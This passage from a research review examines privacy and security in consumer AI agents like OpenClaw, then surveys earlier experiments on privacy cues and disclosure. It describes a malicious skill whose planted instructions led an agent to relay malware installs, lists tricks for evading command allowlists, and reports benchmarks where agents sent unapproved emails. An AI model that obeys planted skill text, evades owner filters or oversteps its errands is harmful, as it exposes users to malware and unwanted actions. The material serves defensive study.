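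TechSpot reports that the new version no longer puts credentials that users enter on request into the chat history or the model's context, and that owners can connect the password manager 1Password. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* still tells owners to assume that anything in its data folder may contain secrets, and recommends encrypting the whole disk. Disk encryption protects the files if someone steals a laptop while it is switched off, but does not hide them from an agent running under the owner's account.

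OpenClaw's security guide includes a far stricter setup that owners can choose. It keeps the gateway local, blocks shell commands and file tools, and leaves the agent able to do little beyond messaging. This removes much of the danger, but also much of the reason to install OpenClaw. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these agents both more interesting and more dangerous.

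### Local storage and local models

An everyday errand in Rudolph's announcement shows what local storage covers. The user's brother sends an iMessage asking which iPad the user bought for their father, and the user tells the agent to find the answer in their email and reply. Suppose the user types the request into OpenClaw's browser app on the same machine, the model runs in the cloud, and an online provider stores the email.

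| Step | Stays on the machine | Leaves the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The user types the request | The session record | Nothing yet |
| OpenClaw builds the prompt | The original files | The request, earlier conversation, standing instructions and skill texts go to the model company |
| The agent searches the mail | A record of the search | The search terms go to the mail provider |
| The model reads the results | A copy in the transcript | The text of the emails goes to the model company |
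| The agent answers the brother | A copy of the answer | The answer goes through Apple's service to the brother |

The agent probably reveals the most when the model reads the search results. A receipt can show a home address and part of a card number, and the model may have to read several emails to find the right one. The user sees a short answer about an iPad and may never learn which other emails the model company received.

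The local transcript also collects private messages, file contents and search results in one place, so a thief or malicious program doesn't have to search the mail, chat app and documents separately.

Storing conversations locally still protects users against the vendor. Anthropic's *User identity and local data* describes a third-party mode of its desktop app in which users have no Anthropic account and the company keeps no conversation history for them, so a breach at Anthropic could not expose that history. The conversations are less protected on the user's machine. Anthropic says the app does not encrypt them itself, so their safety at rest depends on the device's disk encryption. Other ordinary accounts on the computer cannot read the files, but administrators can. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also stores its transcripts unencrypted, so this weakness is not limited to open-source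 projects.

OpenClaw 2.0 added an incognito mode, a familiar privacy cue with a narrow effect. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that an incognito conversation stays out of the usual transcript and automatic memory and disappears when the gateway restarts. This mainly protects against someone who looks through the disk afterwards. The model provider still receives every message, the agent's tools can still write files and contact outside services, and whoever operates the gateway can watch the conversation live.

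If the model runs locally, the model company no longer receives any data. In the iPad errand, the prompt and the emails would stay on the machine, but the search terms and the answer would still go out. Switching to a local model leaves most of the software's security flaws in place. OpenClaw lets owners swap models without altering the rest of the program, and only 2 of the 470 advisories concerned the connection to the model. An owner who switches keeps the gateway, chat channels and command rules that account for most of the other advisories.

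### Open source and malicious skills

Open code is supposed to make software safer because outsiders can find and repair flaws. Outsiders filed 470 advisories for OpenClaw in 11 weeks. Suwansathit and colleagues could compare the code line by line before and after each repair to confirm what had changed, which no outsider can do for a closed agent. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) could try out five commercial agents but could not examine how any of them represented the user's rules internally.

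But the repairs often came late. The Nextcloud Talk flaw survived several releases because the project's automatic tests checked whether matching on names worked, but not whether it was safe. For Telegram, one test confirmed that a sender listed by username could get through. When the developers fixed the flaw, they renamed the test and reversed its expected result. Anyone could have read the earlier test and objected. The repair needed no new technology and mostly involved deleting lines.

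Openness is less useful when the code changes faster than people can review it. Rudolph counts 933 contributors to version 2.0, 569 of them new to the project, and over 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), about half of all those the project had ever merged. The release took nearly two months, so the average was more than 250 pull requests a day. A careful audit from June would have covered a substantially different program.

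Add-on skills are also a difficulty because a harmful one can be perfectly readable. Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed a skill called "yahoofinance" from ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills. It had no financial functions. The instructions listed an extra tool as a requirement for stock data. To get it, Windows users had to download a program and Mac users had to paste a command into their terminal. Both delivered the attacker's code.

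The attack exploited the user's trust in the agent. OpenClaw gave the skill's text the same standing in the model's context as the owner's instructions, and the agent passed on the demand for the extra tool as if it were a normal requirement. Because the user then ran the program themselves, OpenClaw's command rules did not apply, and an approval prompt would not have stopped it. A scan of the skill's files for dangerous programs would have found none, because the harmful code was on other websites.

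A user reported the skill in a public GitHub discussion, a small example of open review working. Reading the main program's code would not have protected anyone from this skill, though one case cannot show how common malicious skills are. At the time of the analysis, OpenClaw did not check a skill's files against a signature or any other proof of origin. According to TechSpot, version 2.0 shows users where a plugin comes from before they install it, but they still have to judge whether to trust the source.

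The security value of open source is therefore considerable, but it is confined to the program's own code.

### When a control on screen limits the agent

Whether permission settings and approval prompts directly limit what an agent can do, as they appear to, depends on how the software implements them. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set rules for an agent. They divide each system into how the user states a rule, how the system translates it, and how the system enforces it.

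Suppose a user types the rule "Send my passport details only to airlines." The simplest design adds this sentence to the agent's instructions and relies on the model to follow it, so injected text or an ordinary misreading can defeat the rule. Another design has a second model review each action. This catches some mistakes, but an attacker may find wording that fools the second model too. A stronger design uses ordinary code to check the destination against a list of airline websites before the agent sends anything, which blocks transfers to other sites even if the model has been misled.

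Even the strong design can enforce the wrong rule. If a model drew up the list from the user's sentence, the list might include a fake airline or omit a booking service the user wanted. The settings page shows the same sentence in every case, so the user can't tell from it how firm the limit is.

Of the 21 proposals, 12 enforced rules without leaving the decision to an AI model, and three of those did so by asking the user. Michael and Roesner also checked whether the proposals required little effort from the user and whether their rules had a precise formal meaning. No proposal fully achieved all three. Only one treated the agent's provider as a possible adversary, so even a well-built permission system usually doesn't limit the provider's use of data.

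Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. The agents tended towards one of two extremes: they either asked for approval often, or had a model review actions automatically and gave the user little insight or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give it in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote machine, they could not set any permission rules for the browser. The commercial agents were ahead of most of the proposals in one respect, because users could change their rules later.

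OpenClaw's command rules show that ordinary code can fail as well. An owner can list the commands the agent may run, and the program compares each command with the list. It used to do this by examining the text of the command, which assumes that the text reveals what will happen. Suwansathit and colleagues describe several ways round it:

- A command can continue on a second line, so a filter that reads the lines separately misjudges the whole.
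- BusyBox is a single program that contains many others, so permission to run it may amount to permission to run all of them.
- Many programs accept shortened option names, so a filter that looks for the full name of a dangerous option misses the abbreviation.

These and similar tricks produced many flaws, and the command rules account for 77 advisories in all. The OpenClaw security guide recommends a sandbox where an owner needs a strong boundary, because approvals cannot account for everything a script may do once it runs. If it is set up properly, a sandbox restricts what the agent can reach however the command is worded. But the sandbox accounts for 39 advisories of its own, including 2 critical ones.

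Version 2.0 also tightened approvals. According to OpenClaw's changelog, it keeps a record of standing permissions, which the owner can revoke. A one-time approval expires if the automation it covers starts to behave differently.

### How often agents overstep

Apart from software flaws, agents make errors of their own, which need no attacker. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, measured these errors by giving assistants errands in a simulated world of shops, clinics, landlords and friends. Some tasks contained traps, such as a user saying "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user has not approved, where the assistant should ask before sending it. Each trap had a matched control in which the user did want the message sent, so an assistant could not score well by refusing to act.

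The researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo, one of the assistants they tested. They tested the full version of Fo and a version without the guardrails that check outgoing messages. They also tested three language models, each with Fo's tools and a one-sentence instruction, and OpenClaw with its default settings.

| Assistant | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Controls passed |
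|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| Three models with a basic instruction | 50–64% | 59–75% | 94–95% |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% |

Wajo has an interest in this result, and its staff designed both the product and the test. OpenClaw also had fewer tools. For example, it lacked Fo's task list and reached the user's contacts through a more awkward route. Olieslagers and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the gap in completed errands. It is less clear how having fewer tools would explain the unrequested emails.

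The violation rates probably overstate serious harm. Olieslagers and colleagues read the 163 violations by the three basic models and judged 76 to be clear harms. The rest were debatable or resulted from errors in the grading or the test equipment. If OpenClaw's 46 violations in 174 trap runs divide similarly, clear harm occurred in about one run in eight. The traps were designed to provoke mistakes, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

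OpenClaw did about as well on the traps as the better basic models, which gives no sign that being open source and self-hosted made it more or less likely to overstep. The experiment could not isolate those features, because OpenClaw also differed from the others in many other ways. Fo's guardrails did appear to help. With them on, the model still tried to send much the same unwanted emails, but the guardrail held them back and Fo asked the user. The guardrail also sometimes removed details that the user had wanted to share.

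### Comparing local agents with hosted ones

Hosted agents avoid several of the problems above. The company configures the gateway, installs patches and controls access, presumably more skillfully than most owners would. An agent that runs on a remote machine, as Muse does in Meta's cloud, cannot delete files on the user's laptop unless the user connects the two. These are substantial advantages for someone who would never change OpenClaw's defaults or keep up with its updates.

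Hosted agents still make errors. Muse told a buyer that the seller was at the door when he was not. A user of ChatGPT's agent mode also had no permission rules to restrict the remote browser. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who argues that agents break down existing security boundaries by design because they have to read files, use credentials and contact other services. This applies wherever the agent runs. Hosting also puts many users' records with one company, so a single breach or policy change can affect all of them.

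There is more audit evidence about self-hosted agents than about hosted commercial ones. Olieslagers and colleagues could not run a like-for-like test of the commercial assistants closest to Fo because outsiders cannot run them on the tasks automatically. They tested OpenClaw partly because anyone can install it. A count of 470 reported flaws in OpenClaw and none in a hosted rival is therefore better evidence of which product outsiders can inspect than of which is safer.

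For an individual user, the comparison depends on which harm they most want to avoid and how much upkeep they will do. Someone who chooses a local agent for privacy can limit many of the added risks by turning on the sandbox, avoiding unknown skills and installing updates promptly.

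## Experiments on control, reassurance and local processing before AI agents

The most relevant experiments on how privacy and control cues change behaviour predate AI agents and involve surveys, digital wallets and phone apps. Most measured how much personal information people gave away when they saw different cues, and the results were mixed.

### The control paradox

In a 2010 draft, Brandimarte and colleagues use Facebook's News Feed, launched in 2006, to illustrate their distinction between the release of information, access to it and its use. The feed put friends' latest activity, such as a change of relationship status, on each user's front page. Users could already find all of this on one another's profiles, so the feed released nothing new, but it made access easier and users protested. Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that users had a rational reason to object, because people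 are less likely to misuse information they have to go looking for. They suggest that the feed also made users notice how little control they had over access and use.

In three experiments with university students, Brandimarte and colleagues tested whether control over the release of personal information affects how much people disclose. In Study 1, 132 students filled in a survey for a campus networking site that was supposedly about to open. It had 40 questions about their lives in the city and on campus, some much more intrusive than others, and students could skip any of them. The researchers told 67 students that the site would publish a profile containing their answers, and told the other 65 that it would publish a randomly chosen half of the profiles.

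The random draw halved the chance that anyone would see a student's answers, so answering was less risky. Yet students who faced the draw answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% among students whose answers were certain to be published. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that the draw made students more cautious by reducing their sense of control over the release of their information.

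An obvious objection is that the draw also halved the expected benefit of answering. Suppose a student gains B from having an answer published, loses C in privacy, and spends effort e writing it. If publication is certain, the student should answer when B − C is greater than e. If the chance of publication is one half, B − C must be greater than 2e.

If, for illustration, B is 10 and e is 1, a harmless question with a privacy loss of 2 is worth answering in both cases, because the net benefit is 8 when publication is certain and 4 under the draw. An intrusive question with a privacy loss of 8.5 has a net benefit of 1.5 when publication is certain, which is more than e, but only 0.75 under the draw, which is less. A student who cared nothing about control could therefore skip intrusive questions under the draw that they would answer if publication were certain.

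Brandimarte and colleagues reply that students answered fewer intrusive questions than harmless ones, so they must have been trying to protect themselves. But the student in this example does that too. The researchers also found no significant difference in how much the two groups wrote when answering open-ended questions, though less motivated students should have written less. This is better evidence, but those questions were about courses and enrolment, and with 132 students the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

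Study 2 provides a stronger answer because it also measured how worried students were. It used a shorter survey with 200 students and varied whether publication depended on a random draw and whether the audience was students only or students and faculty. Students who faced the draw reported more concern about privacy, even when their profiles would be visible only to other students and the comparison group's profiles were certain to reach both students and faculty. A lower benefit might explain why they skipped questions, but not why they were more worried.

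Study 2 also tested whether control over release distracts people from who will have access. Adding faculty to the audience made students less willing to answer intrusive questions when publication was uncertain, but had less effect when it was certain. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because it is barely statistically significant and one of the supporting results contains an error. The paper gives a p-value of 0.052 for a test statistic that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.39.

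Another weakness of Studies 1 and 2 is that a random draw adds uncertainty as well as reducing control. Cofone argues that uncertainty about risk explains many privacy choices that look inconsistent. The students knew the odds, so they didn't face the deep uncertainty Cofone has in mind, but they may still have wondered why the site would publish only half the profiles. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same 50% chance of publication and let half of them run the draw themselves.

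Study 3 avoids the random draw. The researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, and said they planned to publish the anonymous answers in a research bulletin. One group read that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer, so they could refuse only by skipping the question. The other groups had boxes to tick if they agreed to publication, and could answer without ticking them. The table shows how much more these groups published than the group without boxes, in percentage points, and how much of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for students' reported privacy concern.

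| Control over publication | Extra answers published | After adjusting for concern |
|---|---|---|
| One box for all ten answers | 25 | 22 |
| A box for each answer | 36 | 30 |
| One box for all ten answers, plus boxes for gender, age and country of birth | 24 | 18 |

All the students who had a single box for releasing all their answers ticked it, and all those who could also release their gender, age and country of birth released all three. Releasing these details made them easier to identify, but they answered the sensitive questions about as readily as students whose demographic details stayed private.

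Asking for permission explicitly seems to have changed how the students behaved, since the group without boxes published much less in the same bulletin. A belief that an anonymous answer in a research bulletin was harmless could explain why the students all ticked the box, but not this difference between groups. It is less clear that the request worked by reassuring them. Students with boxes reported less concern, but adjusting for concern removed only 12% to 25% of the effect. A polite request may also have made students want to help the researchers. Those with a single box agreed to publication before they answered the questions, and some may then have felt committed.

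The boxes gave students no control over who would read the bulletin or how readers would use the answers. Similarly, an AI agent's permission screen controls what the agent can access but not how the information is used later.

Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective standard for how much a student should have disclosed. They argue that students chose badly because their decisions depended on whether they had a box to tick and not on how easily readers could identify them. This is good evidence that students were inconsistent, but it doesn't show whether those with boxes disclosed too much or those without them disclosed too little.

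No one appears to have published a direct replication of the three studies. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tests whether AI models playing the part of human users reproduce the results of 11 experiments, including the control paradox. Because it compares the models with the original finding, it adds no evidence about people.

Masur and Ranzini, in the *Journal of Communication*, closely replicated three other influential studies of disclosure on social networks. About two-thirds of the original effects were significant and in the same direction, but people with greater privacy concern tended to disclose more, contrary to expectation. This is compatible with Brandimarte and colleagues' explanation, because people who share a lot also have more to worry about, and lowering one person's concern could still lead that person to share more.

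An experiment by Keith and colleagues poses a more direct challenge. *Order of Control and Perceived Control over Personal Information* (2020) describes it in a review of earlier work. By default, the software shared participants' information with all other players. The easier the privacy controls were to use, the more likely participants were to restrict that sharing. Control can therefore lead people to protect their information, at least when sharing is the default and the setting is easy to change. The default probably does not explain the whole difference between the experiments, because Brandimarte and colleagues ran an extra version of Study 3 with publication as the default and found results similar to those of the original.

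### The encryption message at MIT

The students in Study 3 had a real choice about publication. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) instead studied a statement that was closer to advertising. The statement was true and described one kind of protection, but it was irrelevant to the decisions people made afterwards. The paper appeared in *MIS Quarterly* nine years after its first version.

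In autumn 2014, the MIT Bitcoin Club offered $100 in Bitcoin to each of the university's 4,494 undergraduates, and 3,108 signed up for a digital wallet. During sign-up, students could use an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to send the organizers their wallet address. They all read a short description of PGP, and a randomly chosen half also saw an extra passage, which is reproduced in the slides *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2018). According to this passage, only the sender and receiver could read a message encrypted with PGP, and Yahoo and Google planned to build PGP into their email services. The passage also quoted a newspaper's claim that such encryption helps to "keep the prying eyes of everyone from governments to Internet service providers" off people's messages.

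PGP protected students against one attack, in which someone intercepts the message containing the wallet address and substitutes another address to steal the money. It did not hide their later transactions, which could still be visible to the public, the wallet company or the government, depending on the wallet.

In the first version of *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) looked at three later choices that could make a student harder to track. Students shown the passage protected themselves less in all three, although the researchers had expected it to make them think more about privacy and protect themselves more.

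| Protective choice | Without the passage | With the passage | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a mixing service, which pools transactions so that the public cannot easily trace them | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1,882 |
| Gave the wallet company no phone number or home address | 69.2% | 65.6% | 1,410 |
| Did not link the wallet to a bank account | 88.2% | 84.9% | 1,410 |

Mixing fell by about 45%, but the numbers are small, with roughly 21 students in one group and 12 in the other. The differences for mixing and bank accounts are significant only at the 10% level, at which chance alone would produce a false positive one time in ten. The difference for phone numbers and addresses isn't significant even at that level. For bank accounts, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 percentage points to no fall. The 2017 paper calls the results "only suggestive", but the 2026 abstract states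 the conclusion without qualification.

According to the abstract, the effect occurred regardless of how much students said they valued privacy, but the 2017 estimates for bank accounts leave room for doubt. Among students who cared less about privacy from the government, the passage reduced the share keeping their bank account separate by an estimated 5.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 points among those who cared more. This difference could be due to chance, but the estimates give no reason to think both groups were equally affected.

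The comparison also leaves out students who had abandoned Bitcoin, and the figures on phone numbers, addresses and bank accounts cover only students whose wallets were run by a company. If the passage influenced who stayed or which wallet they chose, the remaining groups would not be fully comparable.

The researchers also did not measure whether the passage made students feel safer. They suggest an illusion of protection as one possible explanation. Another is that the encryption step put some students off. About 55% of all students tried it, and only about half of those succeeded. If the passage persuaded more students to try, it may also have left more of them frustrated and unwilling to do more to protect their privacy.

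The order in which wallets appeared on the sign-up page had a much larger and clearer effect than any effect of reassurance. When a wallet that hid transactions from companies came first, 28.7% of students chose a wallet of that kind, compared with 15.5% when no such wallet came first. Extra information about each wallet's strengths and weaknesses reduced the effect of the order but did not remove it. A free pizza also had a larger effect than reassurance. When students were asked for their friends' contact details, it cut the share who gave only false email addresses from 5.3% to 2.5%.

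The order effect also makes it harder to interpret people's choice of open-source agents. Electrum, one of the wallets, was open source and harder for the government to track, although its transactions appeared on Bitcoin's public ledger. When it was listed first, 12% of students chose it, compared with 8% when it wasn't. Some people choose an open-source product because it was easy to find, so their choice is weak evidence of whether they consider it safe.

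### Keeping data on the phone

*Let's Do It at My Place Instead?* (Kobsa, Knijnenburg and Livshits, 2014) is the experiment that comes closest to testing a "local" label. It studied client-side personalization, in which an app works out its recommendations on the user's phone and never sends personal data to a company. Supporters had claimed that this would make users feel safer, but apparently nobody had tested it. Livshits had helped develop such systems at Microsoft Research, so the team had some reason to hope the claim was true.

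The researchers invited people in the United States to try an Android app called Check-it-Out, which would supposedly analyze their web browsing, email, Facebook posts, music and calls to recommend things such as concerts and sales. They randomly assigned participants to be told that their data would stay on the phone, or that it would go to Amazon, "the Cloud" or a fictitious company called American Personalization. To make the difference tangible, the app encouraged the first group to switch off their network connection and required the others to keep theirs on.

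The researchers also checked that participants understood where their data would go. Anyone who failed a short test twice had to leave the study, and the 390 people in the final analysis averaged 13.4 out of 15 on a longer test.

The app then asked 12 personal questions, on subjects such as income and relationships, and made 12 requests for permission to track things such as location and app use. Participants could refuse any of them. A survey afterwards measured how protected they felt, how worried they were about privacy and how satisfied they expected to be with the app. The table shows how protected and how worried participants felt relative to the phone group, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary).

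| Where the data went | Felt protection | Privacy concern | Requests granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the phone | 0 | 0 | 68.7% |
| American Personalization | −0.46 | +0.26 | 66.6% |
| Amazon | +0.24 | +0.37 | 67.8% |
| The Cloud | −0.58 | +0.36 | 68.7% |

Keeping data on the phone produced the lowest average concern, but people disclosed about the same amount in every group. The phone and Cloud groups tied for the highest disclosure rate, even though concern was clearly higher in the Cloud group.

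Kobsa and colleagues explain this effect with a statistical model. In the model, where the data go affects how protected people feel, and people who feel more protected worry less about privacy and expect to be more satisfied with the app. Lower concern makes them more willing to answer personal questions, and higher expected satisfaction makes them more willing to allow tracking.

The phone had an advantage at some of these steps, but not all. Participants felt more protected by their phones than by the Cloud or the fictitious company, but less than by Amazon. Earlier research had found that people worry about someone stealing or breaking into their phone, and some participants in the pilot study had raised the same fear. Yet Amazon caused the most concern, possibly because people trusted it to guard their data against thieves but disliked how much Amazon itself would know. Expected satisfaction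 was slightly higher for the phone, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The remaining advantage was then too small to matter much. A rise of one standard deviation in privacy concern cut the odds of answering a personal question by about 22%. People answered 85% of these questions on average. Concern was 0.36 standard deviations lower for the phone than for the Cloud, which should raise that figure by only about one percentage point. A similar calculation for satisfaction gives a gain of about one percentage point in tracking permissions. Together, these gains mean that people would agree to about a quarter of a request more out of 24, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

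Kobsa and colleagues also asked the phone group how protected they would feel with two more features. Remote locking for a lost phone raised that feeling by 0.43 standard deviations, and automatic backups raised it by about 0.1. The model predicts that remote locking would increase the odds of answering a personal question by 7.4% and of granting a tracking request by 5.1%. People only imagined these features, and nobody tested whether having them would change behaviour.

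Participants worried less about the app when data stayed on the phone, but they did not consider the phone the safest place in every respect. Their fear of theft was reasonable, and in Lee and See's terms their trust had some specificity. These results suggest that people do not automatically treat "local" as a sign of general safety.

But the participants were unusually well informed, because the comprehension tests made them think carefully about where their data would go. Someone installing an AI agent may see only the words "runs on your machine". A short label like that could have a stronger effect on people who don't stop to work out what it means, or a weaker one if they don't notice it.

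Participants' willingness to share still depended on the kind of data. Across the four groups, 83% let the app record their phone model and 51% let it track their location. Only 16% let it read their email, 18% let it use the microphone, and nobody let it see their credit card purchases. An AI agent often needs access to the kinds of data that most participants refused to share. The average disclosure rate is a poor guide to such requests because it also includes many harmless questions that almost everyone answered.

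### When reassurance makes people more cautious

A cue can also raise perceived risk. Brandimarte and colleagues cite research by John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011), which found that privacy assurances can make people "clam up". An assurance may make people think about a danger they would otherwise have ignored. An informal-looking survey can lead people to reveal more, even though its informality may be a sign that the researchers will protect the answers less carefully.

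Athey and colleagues expected something similar when they designed their encryption message. If it had reminded students that governments and companies might watch them, the students should have protected themselves more. The results instead leaned toward less protection, so the same kind of message can apparently either alarm or reassure people.

*The Hidden Cost of Accommodating Crowdfunder Privacy Preferences* (2014) concluded that offering privacy controls can raise users' concerns and make them less willing to transact. It was a randomized field experiment on a crowdfunding website that let contributors hide information about themselves. The researchers expected a prominent prompt about this option to encourage very small and very large contributions, because people could make them without others knowing. Making contributors more cautious was bad for the platform, but it may have left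 them better off.

A smart-speaker experiment found that the effect of privacy settings on trust depends on the user. In *Will Deleting History Make Alexa More Trustworthy?* (2020), Cho, Sundar and colleagues had 90 people use an app for Amazon's Alexa and varied whether they could adjust its privacy settings and its content. Privacy settings increased trust among ordinary users but reduced it among power users, who are especially experienced and confident with technology. Among people with strong privacy concerns, privacy settings alone reduced trust, but trust was highest when they could adjust the content too.

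The privacy settings made the most worried users trust the speaker less, even though these users already knew there was something to fear. That is hard to explain with a simple theory in which reassurance calms worried people and alarms those who hadn't thought about privacy. The worried users may have taken the settings to confirm that the speaker collected sensitive data. Control over the content perhaps gave them something in return, or made the privacy settings look like part of a generally adjustable product.

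Feedback after the initial decision may have a similar effect. *Order of Control and Perceived Control over Personal Information* describes work by Zhang and Xu suggesting that people may feel less in control when software shows them how it has used their permissions. A log of every file an AI agent has opened could make users more cautious than a settings page would, even though both are control cues. If users had underestimated the agent's access, losing some confidence would bring their trust closer to the actual risk.

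An experiment on agents should therefore measure who becomes more cautious as well as the average effect. If a "local" label reassures half the users and alarms the other half, the average effect could be close to zero even though many people's trust now fits the real risk less well.

### From disclosing facts to granting authority

The three links from a cue to a harm concern perceived risk, behaviour and the resulting harm, and the experiments cover them unevenly.

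| Experiment | Perceived risk | Behaviour | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control paradox, Study 1 | Not measured | Less disclosure despite lower exposure | Not measured |
| Control paradox, Study 2 | More concern despite lower exposure | Less disclosure | Not measured |
| Control paradox, Study 3 | Less concern with explicit control | More disclosure | Not measured |
| MIT encryption message | Not measured | Possibly slightly less self-protection | Not measured |
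| Data kept on the phone | Less concern, but less felt protection than with Amazon | No clear difference | Not measured |
| Crowdfunding controls | Apparently more concern | Less willingness to transact | Not measured |
| Smart-speaker settings | Trust rose or fell depending on the user | Not measured | Not measured |

Study 2 is the best evidence on the first link because the students' concern moved in the opposite direction from their exposure. However, the students became too worried after losing control, so the study is only indirect evidence that gaining control makes people too relaxed. Study 3 gave people more control, but their reported concern accounted for only a small part of the change in behaviour. The phone experiment suggests that the second link can fail even when a cue reduces concern.

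Applying any of these results to AI agents also requires extending them from disclosing information to delegating tasks. Telling an agent your bank balance usually causes harm only if another person misuses that information, but an agent that is allowed to pay your bills can send money to the wrong account without anyone misusing data.

Giving an agent authority is also more open-ended than disclosing information. A student answering a survey knows what the answer contains, but a user who gives an agent access to a mailbox is also granting access to future messages. Withdrawing the permission later won't recall an email the agent has already sent, though being able to withdraw it can make granting access seem less serious than publishing a secret.

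In these experiments, the decisions that came closest to giving software authority were the students' decision to link a bank account and the phone users' decision to allow tracking. Both created a continuing connection. But Athey and colleagues treated the bank link as a loss of privacy from the government and did not study what the wallet might do with the account. Check-it-Out asked to observe people's activities and recommend things to them, but not to act for them.

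People may be more careful about giving an agent authority to act than about disclosing information in a survey, because it is easier to picture an agent wasting money than a stranger misusing a survey answer. Or they may be less careful, because an agent offers immediate help and a survey offers almost none. People using an agent must also decide how closely to check its work. None of the disclosure experiments could show whether a reassuring label makes people check less, because students had nothing to supervise after handing in a survey.

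## Surveys and interviews on what people think these features protect

Researchers can also ask people what they think a feature protects. The answers provide evidence about perceived risk, but they reveal a mistake only if someone has established what the feature actually protects.

### Where the data go

In *Privacy across the boundary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 412 people in China about home assistants such as Xiaodu and Alexa, and interviewed 40 of them. Each participant rated the privacy risk of several arrangements for 35 to 40 kinds of data, such as the location an assistant uses to call a taxi, from 1 (least risky) to 7 (most risky).

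| What happens to the data | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|
| Stay on the device | 4.59 |
| Travel only within the home network | 4.55 |
| Travel over the internet to outside servers | 4.89 |
| Go to the assistant's provider | 4.66 |
| Go to third-party companies | 4.85 |

People saw no extra risk in data moving from the device to the rest of the home, but they rated the risk 0.34 points higher once the data went out over the internet. Their ratings also rose by 0.19 points when data went from the provider to third parties. In the interviews, people described the home as a place they controlled. One said that when data leave it, their "guard goes way up immediately". Another compared third-party sharing to hiring a bodyguard who invites strangers into the house.

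These boundaries appear sharper in the interviews than in the ratings. A rise of 0.34 points is about 6% of the scale's range, and data that never left the device still scored above the midpoint of 4. Participants also rated all the arrangements for the same data, which made the contrast obvious. Someone who sees a single product with an "on-device" label might react less strongly.

It is also unclear how many people shared this view. Within each of five categories of data, participants ranked the device, the home and the internet in much the same order, with agreement between 0.73 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the categories were combined, agreement was only 0.16. It should have stayed high if most people rated the internet riskiest in every category. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the drop.

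The increase also depended on the task. Sending account details outside the home added 0.56 points when the purpose was viewing a map, but sending a location to order a ride added only 0.28, because people saw the location as necessary for the service. People may similarly discount the risk of giving an AI agent access to data if they can see why the agent needs it, and almost any file or message is useful for some task.

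### Encryption and anonymization

Zhang and colleagues also found that when the description said data sent over the internet would be encrypted, perceived risk in all five categories fell to about the level for data that stayed in the home.

Whether this was a mistake depends on how people understood the question. People who rated only the risk during transmission were right to lower their estimate. But encryption in transit does not stop the recipient from reading the data, so people who rated everything that might happen to the data should have rated sending them as riskier than keeping them at home. At least one interviewee pointed out that encryption covers how data travel but not who may use them afterwards.

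Virtual private networks (VPNs) can cause the same confusion. A VPN encrypts traffic between the user's device and the VPN company's server, so the owner of a café's Wi-Fi cannot see which sites the user visits, but the VPN company can. If an agent runs behind a VPN, its prompts still reach the model provider. A survey would have to ask about each of these possible observers separately to detect false beliefs about encryption or VPNs.

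Anonymization, which removes identifying details, did less to reassure people about third parties. It significantly lowered perceived risk in four of the five categories, but in four of the five, perceived risk was still higher than when data stayed on the device. The reduction was 0.22 points for the history an assistant uses to send emails and 0.01 for preferences in sound games. Interviewees doubted that unknown companies would anonymize data as promised, or that anyone could anonymize the sounds and layout of a home. They had little information to judge by. Zhang and colleagues found that five of ten providers did not make clear in their public documents whether they anonymized data.

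Promises of anonymity affected people's willingness to take part in research far more than any other feature tested in *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* (Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, 2026). In the survey, 157 people in the United States each judged 12 imaginary studies in which they would chat with a language model. The descriptions varied seven features, including how long the researchers would keep the data and whether they would anonymize them. If the data were fully anonymous, people were more willing to take part when outside researchers and industry partners could reuse them.

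Participants read in the description, as a fact, that nobody could trace the conversation back to them. Alzughbi and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to guarantee for free conversation, because people can identify themselves through what they type. The participants were right to accept the promise in an imaginary study, but the same trust in a real one could lead them to reveal too much. They may have been less sceptical than the Chinese participants because the promise was more definite, because it came from researchers, or because attitudes differ between the two countries.

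### Who runs the model

Alzughbi and colleagues also varied who had developed the model. Some descriptions named OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others named ScienGPT, a fictional model attributed to the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. Overall, the developer made no significant difference to people's willingness to take part, or to how comfortable, safe or trusting they felt.

The study did not test local inference or self-hosting, because the descriptions did not mention which machine the model ran on. The trust question was also about the researchers conducting the study, so people could have distrusted OpenAI and still given the same answer.

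The developer did matter in some combinations. When a study involved medical advice and would not use the data for training, people considered it less safe if it used OpenAI's model. When a study involved film recommendations, using OpenAI's model made people less willing to take part if the researchers kept the data for two months, but more willing if they kept it indefinitely. That reversal is hard to explain and may be due to chance. Seven features give 56 combinations of two or three, and testing each against six outcomes would take 336 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 17 of these would appear significant by chance.

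Many participants may also have been unable to interpret the developer's name. They averaged 6.7 out of 8 on a quiz about AI, but 84% were unaware of the distinction between corporate and independent models. General knowledge of AI may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone understands who receives their data.

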